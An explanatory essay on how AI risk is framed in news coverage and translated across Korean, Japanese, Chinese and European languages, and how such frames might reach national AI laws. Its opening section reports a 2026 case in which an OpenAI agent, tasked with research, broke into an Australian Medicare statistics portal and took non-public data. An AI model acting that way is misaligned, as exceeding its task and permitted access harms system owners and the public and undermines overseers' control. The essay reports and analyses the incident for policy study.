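# How AI risk is framed in Korean, Japanese, Chinese and European-language debate, and what this does to national policy

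## What is a risk frame, and how could it reach a law?

Artificial intelligence can harm people in ways as different as a faked sexual image and a machine that nobody can switch off, and governments have started to write laws about it. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. South Korea's National Assembly passed an AI Basic Act that December, Japan's Diet passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and China has a growing set of narrower rules alongside non-binding safety frameworks. These laws address different dangers and place duties on different people. Part of the reason may be that newspapers, ministries and experts in each country describe the danger differently, in their own language and with their own recent scandals in mind. This is hard to establish, because a country's debate and its laws can resemble each other for many reasons.

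### The four parts of a frame

Researchers in communication call such a description a frame. The American scholar Robert Entman, in *Framing* (1993), gave the definition that suits policy best. To frame an issue is to select some parts of reality and make them more noticeable in a text. A complete frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. In Entman's cold war example, American news presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy. In an argument over policy, the moral judgement matters mostly because it settles who is to blame, so a frame of AI risk consists of a problem, a cause, a responsible party and a remedy. Many texts supply only two or three of these.

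Entman's evidence that wording can change a choice comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. 72 percent chose the certain one. When the same programmes were described as 400 people dying for certain or a two-in-three chance of all 600 dying, 22 percent chose the certain one. But a laboratory favours such an effect, because nobody there offers a competing description. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it, since they already have frames of their own.

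### One break-in, four stories

In June 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government website. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and ran internally without the usual safeguards of the public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. The company had documented the incident by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September.

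If this is framed as a crime, the problem is an unlawful entry. But nobody seems to have intended one, and criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. A government review therefore recommended, among other things, exploring a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendations. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wanted to rule out the excuse that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

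A security agency would describe the break-in differently. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD)'s *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) dates from 22 June, three days after the break-in but before anyone in Canberra knew about it. (The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.) In the statement, the problem is exposed systems, the cause is that AI shortens the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it, and the remedy is better basic defences. A law based on this frame would put its duties on the portal's operator, which was the victim of the break-in.

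Framed as a product defect, the same event is a failure of design, and the remedy is a duty on the maker. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* lists such a duty among Australia's plans, a Digital Duty of Care that would require AI companies to build in safety from the start. But OpenAI had not sold this agent to anyone, so a law that applies only once a product goes on the market would not have covered it.

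The last telling is loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The government itself called the agent "rogue". *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* (2026) reports that one government man described the affair to the political journalist Michelle Grattan as a science fiction scenario come to life. Strictly, the June break-in is only a warning sign of lost control. The agent did something its task did not call for, but nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI was unable to stop it. The matching remedies are mandatory reports of misbehaviour, including near misses, and outside testing of models before anything worse happens. One recommendation is that the government consider reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". "Misaligned" is the AI safety field's term for a system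 that pursues something other than what its makers intended.

All four frames can appear in one document. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* has separate headings for reporting obligations, regulatory frameworks, criminal offences and the government's own cyber security. It is therefore more useful to see which frame ends up with a binding duty attached than to count the frames in a policy paper.

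### Getting attention

Agenda-setting concerns which issues get attention, while framing concerns what people take an issue to be. People often confuse the two. In Entman's example, the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was at the top of the American agenda, but the news offered only two remedies: war soon, or sanctions first with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly mentioned. A country's newspapers can likewise cover AI heavily and hardly mention loss of control. Counting articles therefore shows how much attention AI gets, but someone has to read them to identify the frame.

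How much attention a harm receives may have little to do with its size. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. In its model, news of a danger passes through "stations" such as scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends, each of which strengthens some parts of the message, drops others and adds its own. Heavy coverage, open disputes among experts, dramatic detail and words with strong associations can all amplify a risk. People's responses then have their own effects, which spread outwards like ripples. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, rival French makers were pleased until worldwide consumption fell by more than a quarter for every producer. The same process can also reduce attention to a risk, as with radon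 in houses and driving without seat belts, two well-documented dangers in which the public took little interest.

The paper's most useful idea for AI is "signal value". A train crash that kills many people may change little, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that the experts don't understand the reactor and that worse accidents will follow. The radiation released in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, will probably kill nobody, but stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power followed around the world. The Medicare break-in looks like another case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "minor" in terms of privacy, but announced a new AI safety regulator the same day.

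The amplification metaphor has a weakness. *It was titanic*, a commentary from the James Hutton Institute, asks whether amplification makes a risk louder or riskier. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk separate from the social one, which makes it hard to say that any country has overreacted. They also offered only a "fledgling" framework and did not claim that it could predict which events would be amplified. The framework works better for identifying what to compare between countries than for explaining their differences.

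Political scientists use a narrower term, "focusing event", for a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. Because the harm must be visible, the break-in of 19 June became a focusing event only in late September, when Australians heard of it. Some harms never become focusing events. A biased hiring system may harm far more people than the Medicare agent did, but not on any particular day.

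The same shock can lead to different policies in different countries. The standard comparison is *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009), which examines nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The two countries responded very differently to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and needed "containment". In Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", with nuclear power as part of building the nation. Jasanoff and Kim call such ideas sociotechnical imaginaries. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* (Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling), the plan for a study that added Germany, defines them as "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on scientific and technical projects. An imaginary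 is broader and slower to change than a frame, which belongs to a particular text about a particular problem. Institutions hold on to an imaginary for decades as their picture of the good future, and it affects which frames sound sensible.

Researchers can easily argue in a circle by inferring a country's imaginary from its laws and then using it to explain those laws. To avoid this, they need to find the imaginary in documents that predate the law and, ideally, concern another technology. Korean nuclear policy is a decent source of such documents, and Korea's AI Basic Act is a good case to try this on because it is the best-documented test of whether frames reach law.

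### "Catastrophic" and "near-term"

In most debates about AI, people divide the dangers into catastrophic risk and near-term harm. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a permanent loss of human control. Near-term harm is damage AI already does to identifiable people, such as sexual deepfakes, fraud, discrimination or lost work. The first label refers to size and the second to time, so a catastrophe could also be near. Many possible harms fall between a deepfake of one schoolgirl and the end of humanity, such as an AI-run attack that closes a city's hospitals for a week. The Medicare break-in did almost no damage to anyone, but it involved the kind of behaviour that worries people who fear catastrophe.

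Loose usage makes this worse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives examples from both camps. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio did much the same with "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential". The paper proposes reserving "existential" for human extinction. A translator who finds several of these words in one English article has to guess whether the writer meant different things by them.

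The sharpest statement of the dispute over priorities is a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. The editors wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument, which holds that money, talent and attention go to unlikely disasters while marginalized people wait for justice. A second objection is that fears of lost control rest on abilities that real AI systems often lack. This objection has been harder to make since an agent hacked a government portal while researching health spending.

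Other people reject the division itself, on the grounds that the same opaque, poorly supervised systems produce both kinds of harm. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives this view some support. It analysed 3,555 research papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Yet 95.4 percent of the papers did not engage with the other field in any depth. Open attacks were rare, though more common in ethics papers (1.48 percent) than in safety papers (0.34 percent). These small percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the papers and its scores only moderately matched the researchers' own first readings. The broader finding that the two groups ignore each other is probably safe.

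One claim about agenda-setting is that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about existential threats, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. Existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Worry about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and people rated those harms as likelier than catastrophe throughout. In one of the three experiments, there was some sign that people took the impact of immediate harms less seriously after reading about existential threats, but the next experiment did not reproduce this. This is good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers, but it comes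 from two English-speaking countries and does not show whether a minister with time for only one bill would be distracted.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### From a text to a fine

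The simplest way a frame could shape law in another language starts with a source text, often in English, such as an open letter or a company's safety report. Somebody translates it and newspapers report on it. Readers start to worry, parliament passes a law in response, and a regulator enforces it. Any of these steps can fail, so each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
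|---|---|---|
| Source text to translation | A dated translation whose problem, cause and remedy a reader can check against the original | Local experts and officials work from the English |
| Translation to news | Articles that repeat the translator's wording or credit the translation | Newspapers used the same terms earlier |
| News to public concern | Experiments, or surveys from before and after the coverage | Concern rose first, or follows people's own experience |
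| Public concern to parliament | Bills, minutes or speeches that cite the event or the worry | The draft is older than the worry, or follows a foreign law |
| Parliament to enforcement | Staff, inspections and penalties for the danger in question | A duty with no regulator or penalty behind it |

Messages change as people pass them on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which the perceived risk grew as a message on a controversial topic moved along a chain of people. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, observed within English that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood. Translation adds the same difficulty, so the first translation of "loss of control" to catch on may fix the frame for everyone who writes later.

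Officials may also read the English text themselves and act without waiting for the public. They may instead copy another government's law, which is the main rival explanation. Influence may also run from politicians to the press. Entman thought that a news frame mostly shows which powerful people won the contest to define the issue.

The easiest test of an explanation is whether the events happened in the right order, and it rules out surprisingly many. In Australia, the break-in came to light in September 2026, the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, and it plans a law for 2027. That order fits a focusing event. But Grattan's headline describes the break-in as reinforcing the prime minister's case for guardrails, and Information Age writes that it gave the government "more fuel". The case for a law already existed, so the break-in can explain at most the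 timing and some of the contents.

Showing that a frame shaped a law's contents requires evidence from drafting documents, such as explanatory notes, committee minutes and successive versions of a clause. The Australian review is unusually clear evidence, because it cites the incident as the reason it was set up and its reporting recommendation is about misbehaving agents. A general reference to "public anxiety" in a minister's speech would be much weaker evidence, because ministers can say that about anything.

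The test researchers most easily skip is looking for countries where the frame was present but no law followed. Newspapers in every country with an AI law are also full of fears about AI, so in a study of only those countries, the frame will seem to have led to each law. If a country had the same fears but passed no law, the frame was not sufficient. Nor was it necessary if another country passed such a law without those fears.

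Enforcement calls for the same suspicion, because a law can name a danger without having any effect on it. When reporters asked Albanese whether the June break-in would have breached his proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

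## What do studies of news coverage outside English show?

English-language warnings about AI can reach a foreign parliament through public opinion only if the news carries them, and researchers can measure news coverage. They usually do this by content analysis, which means collecting articles, sorting what they find into categories by a fixed rule, and counting. The two comparisons that cover the most countries counted only articles in English, so they can't show how people debate AI in Korean or Spanish, but they are still the natural place to start.

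### Twenty-seven countries in one language

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied only English-language articles, which national news outlets in 27 countries had published between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched for them with 41 English keywords in GDELT, a database that tracks news in many languages. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links kept them from retrieving about three quarters of the articles they found, which left 42,853. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to identify articles that reported a negative effect of AI, 16,312 in all, and to summarise and categorise each effect.

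Of the articles that reported something bad, 50.6 percent mentioned a societal risk, such as lost jobs or political deception, and 32.9 percent a legal or rights risk, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on a machine's judgement, appeared in 14.2 percent, and harmful content, such as sexual deepfakes, in 8.3 percent. Existential risk, which here included loss of control as well as extinction, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental damage in 1.9 percent. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent, and lowest in Africa. Fewer than 3 percent of all the AI articles the team collected mentioned existential risk.

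The top of this ranking is probably reliable because the gaps are so large, but the lower places are less certain. On a test set that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.60. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The team then dropped the six categories GPT-4o handled worst, including AI governance and structures of power, so the ranking covers only half of the original categories.

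Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in every region. Allaham and colleagues suspect that English-language media are becoming more alike, perhaps because of the technology industry's influence or shared ideas of what counts as news. They also note that many countries have an English-language press because of British rule. The apparent worldwide agreement may therefore reflect newsrooms that read one another. In countries where most people read another language, English-language newspapers are often written for business people and foreigners.

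*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) later repeated the exercise with 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, again in English and from the same period. This time the countries differed clearly. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25.9 percent of the Israeli articles and 15.5 percent of the Indian ones. This bears on translation as an explanation, because the six countries' coverage differed even though all of it was in English.

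The second comparison also seems to show far more concern about dangerous AI, because its categories are different, not because the press changed. The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" accounted for 20.0 percent of the American articles and 21.4 percent of the Israeli ones, nearly three times the existential share in the first study. The second study took its list of categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which puts extinction and loss of control in the same class as ordinary unreliability. It therefore counted left-leaning American outlets' complaints that ChatGPT has no real moral compass in the same category as right-leaning outlets' articles about AI annihilating humankind.

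### How much of the coverage is about catastrophe?

*Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias et al., 2026) covers 2,705 texts about AI published by six Spanish national news outlets, including El País and El Mundo, from December 2022 to November 2023. "Risks to civilisation and humanity" came first with 27.7 percent, followed by risks to individuals (26.5 percent), while risks to the economy had 17.9 percent. Compared with the 7.2 percent from the English-language articles, this makes the Spanish press seem much more preoccupied with threats to humanity.

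Most of the gap comes from how the statements were counted. The Spanish team searched their texts for the word *riesgo* ("risk") and kept 547 statements that named who or what was in danger. Of these, 152 concerned civilisation and humanity, which would be at most 5.6 percent of the texts, if each statement came from a different article. The comparable figure for the English articles is just under 3 percent. The Spanish category is also wider, since it includes autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns. Searching for "risk" probably also favours statements about the distant future. A warning about extinction can hardly avoid the word, but an article about a schoolgirl's faked nude picture may never use it, because it describes something that has already happened.

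Monthly counts of statements about civilisation and humanity reached 25 in April 2023, 31 in May and 42 in November. An open letter of 22 March had called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI, a short statement of 30 May compared the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, and in November governments met at the AI Safety Summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration. García-Orosa and colleagues connect the peaks with these events, all of them foreign. This is roughly what one would expect if the Spanish debate about catastrophe was responding to English documents. But the match is loose, because the statement of 30 May can have affected only the last two days of that month's count.

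Journalists accounted for 28.6 percent of the voices in these statements, governments and regulators for 25.6 percent, companies for 21.5 percent, ordinary users for 4.6 percent and campaign groups for 3.8 percent. Spanish readers also encountered a hostile version of the Distraction Argument, in which AI companies deliberately talk about extinction to keep politicians away from laws that would hurt the companies now. García-Orosa and colleagues lean towards this view. Their evidence consists of critics quoted in the press, which is good evidence that the argument was circulating in Spain but no evidence of what the companies intended.

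### Country or newspaper?

González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, compared one newspaper from each of four countries: Le Soir from French-speaking Belgium, El País from Spain, Le Figaro from France and Público from Portugal. They read all 290 texts that mentioned AI in January 2024 and labelled 271 statements of risk by hand. Manipulation of public opinion was the most common risk, making up 25 percent of statements overall, 42 percent in Le Figaro, 25 percent in El País, 16 percent in Público and 10 percent in Le Soir. The most common risk in Público was AI companies taking other people's work without permission (24 percent, against 10 or 11 percent elsewhere). Statements in Le Soir were spread widely across different risks, and the two most common, the manipulation of desires and feelings and the power of economic interests,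 each made up 13 percent.

The category "general disarray and uncertainty" combined threats to human survival with comparisons to nuclear bombs and unease about the speed of change. It accounted for 22 or 25 percent in El País (the paper gives both figures) and only 2 percent in Le Figaro.

González-Arias and López-García conclude that national contexts shape how the press presents AI's risks. They suggest that Le Figaro's figure may reflect France's polarised politics, and that Público's may reflect Portugal's cultural policies. Both explanations are plausible, but a sample with one newspaper per country can't separate the effect of the country from that of the newspaper. Le Figaro is conservative, while the other three are progressive or centre-left. The sample also averages only 68 statements per newspaper, so a couple of opinion pieces could move a share by several percentage points.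 Events around the month sampled may have affected the coverage too. American newspapers had just accused OpenAI of using their articles without permission, and the World Economic Forum had named disinformation among the gravest global risks at the start of a year in which billions of people could vote. None of the 14 kinds of risk in the sample was specific to one country, and the four newspapers seem to have chosen differently from the same international stories.

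Newspapers in the same country can frame AI very differently, as South Korea shows. *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes research by Mikyung Chang of Korea University on 584 articles from the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh, published between ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the end of June 2023. Two coders assigned the articles to a "development" frame (growth, progress, better lives) or a "crisis" frame (ethical problems and harm). Chosun Ilbo mostly used the development frame, while Hankyoreh used the crisis frame more often, writing about privacy, lost jobs, fake news and manipulation. How hopeful or worried Korean coverage appears therefore depends on which newspaper a researcher samples.

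The English-language data don't support the conclusion that conservative newspapers everywhere play down the dangers of AI. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent). In the American part of the six-country study, 43.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets dealt with malicious use, though in some of them the malicious user was a government that would "make AI woke". Which dangers left-leaning and right-leaning outlets emphasize depends on the country and on how the researchers define a danger.

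### Chips, shares and national pride

A much larger Korean study, Kim and Jung's *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (2025), looked at the public as well as the press to see whether the media amplified the risks of AI, in the sense used by Kasperson and colleagues. Kim and Jung collected 56,468 articles containing the Korean for "generative AI" from Naver, the country's leading news portal. The articles were published by 115 outlets between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected 68,393 readers' comments, up to ten per article, chosen by likes minus dislikes.

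The researchers used a topic model to sort the 1.78 million sentences by subject without having to read them all. A language model turned each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. A second program then grouped the sentences whose lists were similar, and the researchers named each group based on its most distinctive words.

The Korean press wrote about what AI would do for the country's industry. The six largest groups of news sentences covered AI adoption by companies, robots, new business models, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, corporate profits and stock investment, none of which is a risk. The public's comments were gloomier, and many were complaints about the commenters' own savings. The largest group of comments was about short selling, meaning bets that a share price will fall, which many small investors blamed for holding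 down Korean chip stocks. Others dealt with the regulation of games and with losses on cryptocurrency.

Kim and Jung looked for risks in this material by comparing each group with the definitions of 22 known risks. They measured the cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. They took the government's view from an earlier analysis of its guidelines on using generative AI. The table gives the top five risks for each of the three, with a dash for any risk outside the top five.

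| Risk | Place in government guidelines | Place in news articles (score) | Place in comments (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of sensitive information | 1st | – | 5th (0.482) |
| Hallucination (false output) | 2nd | 5th (0.508) | – |
| Privacy | 3rd | – | – |
| Intellectual property | 4th | – | – |
| Bias | 5th | – | – |
| Cybersecurity | – | 1st (0.576) | – |
| Misuse | – | 2nd (0.558) | 1st (0.507) |
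| Industry disruption | – | 3rd (0.518) | 2nd (0.506) |
| Governance | – | 4th (0.510) | 3rd (0.492) |
| Labour market | – | – | 4th (0.483) |

Kim and Jung conclude that the public stresses misuse and lost jobs while the media stress cybersecurity and industry disruption. The evidence for the difference over jobs is weak, because the labour market scored 0.483 in the comments and they consider a score meaningful only from 0.5 upwards. The contrast with the government is weaker still, because it relies on guidelines for people who use a chatbot. Such guidelines naturally warn against pasting in secret documents, and they are poor evidence of what the government thought a law should prevent. The study's data end six months before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, so the coverage came early enough to have influenced it.

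Taiwan's press shows a similar interest in industry, with more national feeling. In *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) drew a systematic sample of 988 articles on generative AI from ETtoday, Liberty Times Net, United Daily News and Economic Daily News. The coverage combined optimism about technology with pride in Taiwan, whose chip factories are central to the world's AI supply. Articles about generative AI therefore often focused on Taiwan's competitiveness. One of the four outlets is a business newspaper, which must explain some of this focus. Still, the study fairly directly supports the idea that a country's industrial position affects how its press describes AI.

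But press coverage of AI can be hopeful without a chip industry. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) examined 818 images from AI articles in six German quality newspapers and magazines, comparing 2019 with November 2022 to October 2023. They coded each image together with its caption and the article's headline. The largest category in both periods was "Chances", meaning opportunities, at 27 percent in the first and 22 percent in the second. Robots, whose images critics accuse of feeding apocalyptic fears, fell from 16 to 7 percent of everything pictured. People made up about 45 percent, usually because the article was about them.

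Worry grew in the German sample, where coders noted a risk in 26 percent of the images in 2019 and in 39 percent after ChatGPT. The "risk" group still hardly changed, from 22 to 21 percent, because much of the increase appeared alongside an opportunity and was counted in a new "mixed" group. The coding of opportunities is the weak point, because the coders agreed on whether one was present only 64 percent of the time, when coin tosses would produce 50 percent agreement.

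In a 2019 comparison cited by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, Kong found people in 85 percent of China Daily's images of AI and 72 percent of those in the New York Times. The images in both newspapers were rather positive overall. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper that publishes in English, largely for foreigners, so its pictures are weak evidence of what People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, prints for readers of Chinese.

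### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Topic models and human coders miss different things. A topic model groups sentences by subject, so a sentence that blames a company can end up in the same group as one that defends it. Splitting articles into sentences also separates a problem from its remedy, and a frame needs both. One comment in the Korean study called ChatGPT "a human-made disaster" and imagined machines keeping people as servants, as in the film *Terminator*. The model put it in the group that Kim and Jung named "cryptocurrencies and damages", a name that gives no sign that a reader had brought up machines taking over.

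A human coder would have recognised that comment. But people can read only a few hundred or a few thousand texts, and they disagree about borderline cases. González-Arias and López-García settled theirs by discussion, a sensible approach that doesn't measure how often two people working separately would choose the same label. A language model can code far more texts, but the choice of categories then matters even more. GPT-4o scored 0.60 when Allaham and colleagues had it choose among 31 detailed categories and 0.90 when they had it choose among seven broad domains. At least part of that improvement probably comes from using broader categories, which no longer distinguish a faulty chatbot from the end of humanity. One check is to run both methods on the same debate and compare the results, as Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker did in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial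 intelligence*.

Each team also made its own decision about where a warning of extinction or lost control belongs.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Where such a warning would go |
|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Articles reporting a negative effect | "Existential risks", a category of its own |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Articles reporting a negative effect | "AI system safety", with ordinary failures |
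| García-Orosa and colleagues, Spain | Statements containing "risk" | "Civilisation and humanity", with weapons and espionage |
| González-Arias and López-García, four newspapers | Statements of risk | "General disarray and uncertainty" |
| Kim and Jung, Korea | Groups of sentences and of comments | No category for extinction; "governance" includes human control |
| Chang in Dolan, Korea | Articles | "Crisis", with every other harm |
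| Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, Germany | Images with captions and headlines | "Risks", with every other harm |

The figures of 7.2, 27.7 and 2 percent can't be compared to find which country is most afraid of AI, because the studies used different methods. The percentages in the 27-country study add up to 115 because one article can mention several risks, while those in the Spanish study add up to 100 because each statement was counted once. The search terms also differed. The Spanish team searched for "AI" and the Korean team for "generative AI", so a Korean article about a deepfake that never used the longer phrase would be missing.

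Shared categories would make it easier to compare coverage across languages. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) proposes four for news about any new technology: how journalists conceive of it, how new it is, what using it is like and how they judge it. The paper applies them to British coverage of big data and generative AI, so it does not test them outside English. None of the four clearly covers who is responsible for a harm or what the government should do about it, and a comparison of policies would need both.

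### What is more recent

Nearly all of this coverage dates from 2022 to 2024, and in those articles AI mostly meant a chatbot that answered questions. The samples end too early to include an agent breaking into a government website or the September 2026 call to slow AI. The 7 percent figure for existential risk therefore doesn't show its share of coverage today. The samples are still the right ones for studying the EU and South Korean laws, because legislators finished those in 2024.

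Maruyama's *An Analysis of Newspaper Editorials Regarding the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* examines how Japanese newspapers judged the plan that the cabinet approved in 2025 to make Japan a leader in developing and using AI. The most common words concerned national strategy, economic growth and geopolitical competition, though AI's risks and malicious use also came up persistently. Maruyama then used correspondence analysis, which maps words and texts so that related ones lie close together. The map's main axis ran from promoting the economy to strictly managing risk. The second ran from industry's concerns, such as skilled staff and infrastructure, to the rights and safety of individuals. The editorials show which choice their writers thought Japan was facing, but they are only a small part of what newspapers print, and they can't have shaped the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet had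 already passed in May.

*Aren't AI risks being downplayed too much?* (2025), an October editorial in the Yomiuri Shimbun, falls near the middle of Maruyama's main line. It complains that criminals and spreaders of disinformation are increasingly misusing generative AI, and it faults the government for making light of this. It argues that unless the danger is taken seriously, the public will not accept AI, however often the government urges people to use it.

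## What changes when AI risk terms are translated?

One hypothesis is that the words available in a language steer readers towards a particular problem, culprit or remedy, and that this shapes the laws written in that language. Words don't match neatly between any two languages, but a mismatch matters only if it remains in a text that people act on and leads them to act differently. Translation can explain at most part of the difference between national debates, since even English-language coverage differs between countries.

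### "Safety" and "security"

In English-language writing on AI, "safety" mostly means protection from accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" means protection from people who intend harm. The choice of term affects who gets the blame. If hospital records leak through an AI agent, calling it a safety problem puts the blame on a careless developer, while calling it a security problem puts the blame on an attacker. Different officials usually deal with each kind of problem.

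Chinese, German and Spanish each have one ordinary word for both "safety" and "security": *anquan*, *Sicherheit* and *seguridad*. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress crime and national security. The plain Chinese or German translation is the same for both names, so a translator has to add something to show the change. The same difficulty arose with a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The Chinese text uses *anquan* for "safe" and *kekao* ("reliable") for "secure".

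French has two words for safety and security, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but which one means safety depends on the industry. In aviation it is *sécurité*, as in the French name of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, while *sûreté* covers measures such as searching passengers for weapons. In nuclear power, *sûreté* means preventing accidents, and *sécurité* is a wider term that also covers protection against sabotage. A French engineer may therefore understand *sûreté de l'IA* differently depending on whether they used to work on aircraft or reactors. France chose *sécurité* for the name of the institute it set up in 2025 to evaluate AI.

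Korean has three words for what English divides into "safety" and "security". *Anjeon* is safety from accidents, *boan* is the security of information or premises, and *anbo* is national security. Japanese has *anzen* for safety, the loanword *sekyuriti* for computer security and *anzen hoshō* for national security. But the Japanese government used none of these in the name of its AI Safety Institute. 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), a page from the prime minister's office about a meeting on 22 October, gives the institute's English name in katakana, the script for foreign words. The name therefore keeps the distinction between "safety" and "security", but only for readers who already know it from English.

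The table gives common translations. For "alignment", the German, French and Spanish words come from the EU AI Act.

| English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 安全 *anquan* | 安全 *anzen*, セーフティ *sēfuti* | 안전 *anjeon* | Sicherheit | sécurité, sûreté | seguridad |
| security | 安全 *anquan* | セキュリティ *sekyuriti* | 보안 *boan* | Sicherheit | sécurité, sûreté | seguridad |
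| national security | 国家安全 *guojia anquan* | 安全保障 *anzen hoshō* | 안보 *anbo* | nationale Sicherheit | sécurité nationale | seguridad nacional |
| existential risk | 生存风险 *shengcun fengxian* | 実存的リスク *jitsuzonteki risuku* | 실존적 위험 *siljonjeok wiheom* | existenzielles Risiko | risque existentiel | riesgo existencial |
| alignment | 对齐 *duiqi* | アラインメント *arainmento* | 정렬 *jeongnyeol* | Ausrichtung | alignement | armonización |
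| superintelligence | 超级智能 *chaoji zhineng* | 超知能 *chōchinō* | 초지능 *chojineung* | Superintelligenz | superintelligence | superinteligencia |

The Chinese term for "existential risk" means "survival risk", which is plainer than the English. The literal Japanese and Korean translations use the word for "existential" from existentialist philosophy, so someone new to the subject might expect a crisis of meaning. Journalists can avoid this confusion by stating the danger explicitly. For example, a headline linked from *アンソロピックCEO、AI開発の減速呼びかけ アルトマン氏とマスク氏も同意* (2026), on AFP's Japanese site AFPBB News, describes AI as a threat to "the survival of humankind". In everyday German, *Existenzangst* is the fear of losing one's livelihood, so a German trade unionist who calls AI an *existenzielle Bedrohung* (existential threat) may well be talking about jobs.

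The AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" once, in its introductory recitals, among possible problems of control. The Spanish word for alignment, *armonización*, is also the usual EU term for bringing national laws into line with one another, and the Korean word, *jeongnyeol*, is also a programming term for sorting data. But the English word is no clearer to an outsider, who would probably think of wheel alignment.

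### One law in several languages

Translation differences in the EU AI Act could have legal consequences, because a court may have to decide what its words mean. The Act exists in 24 official languages. In the *CILFIT* case (1982), the EU's Court of Justice held that all language versions of EU law are equally authentic and that interpreting a provision requires comparing them. When they diverge, judges look at the purpose and general scheme of the rules.

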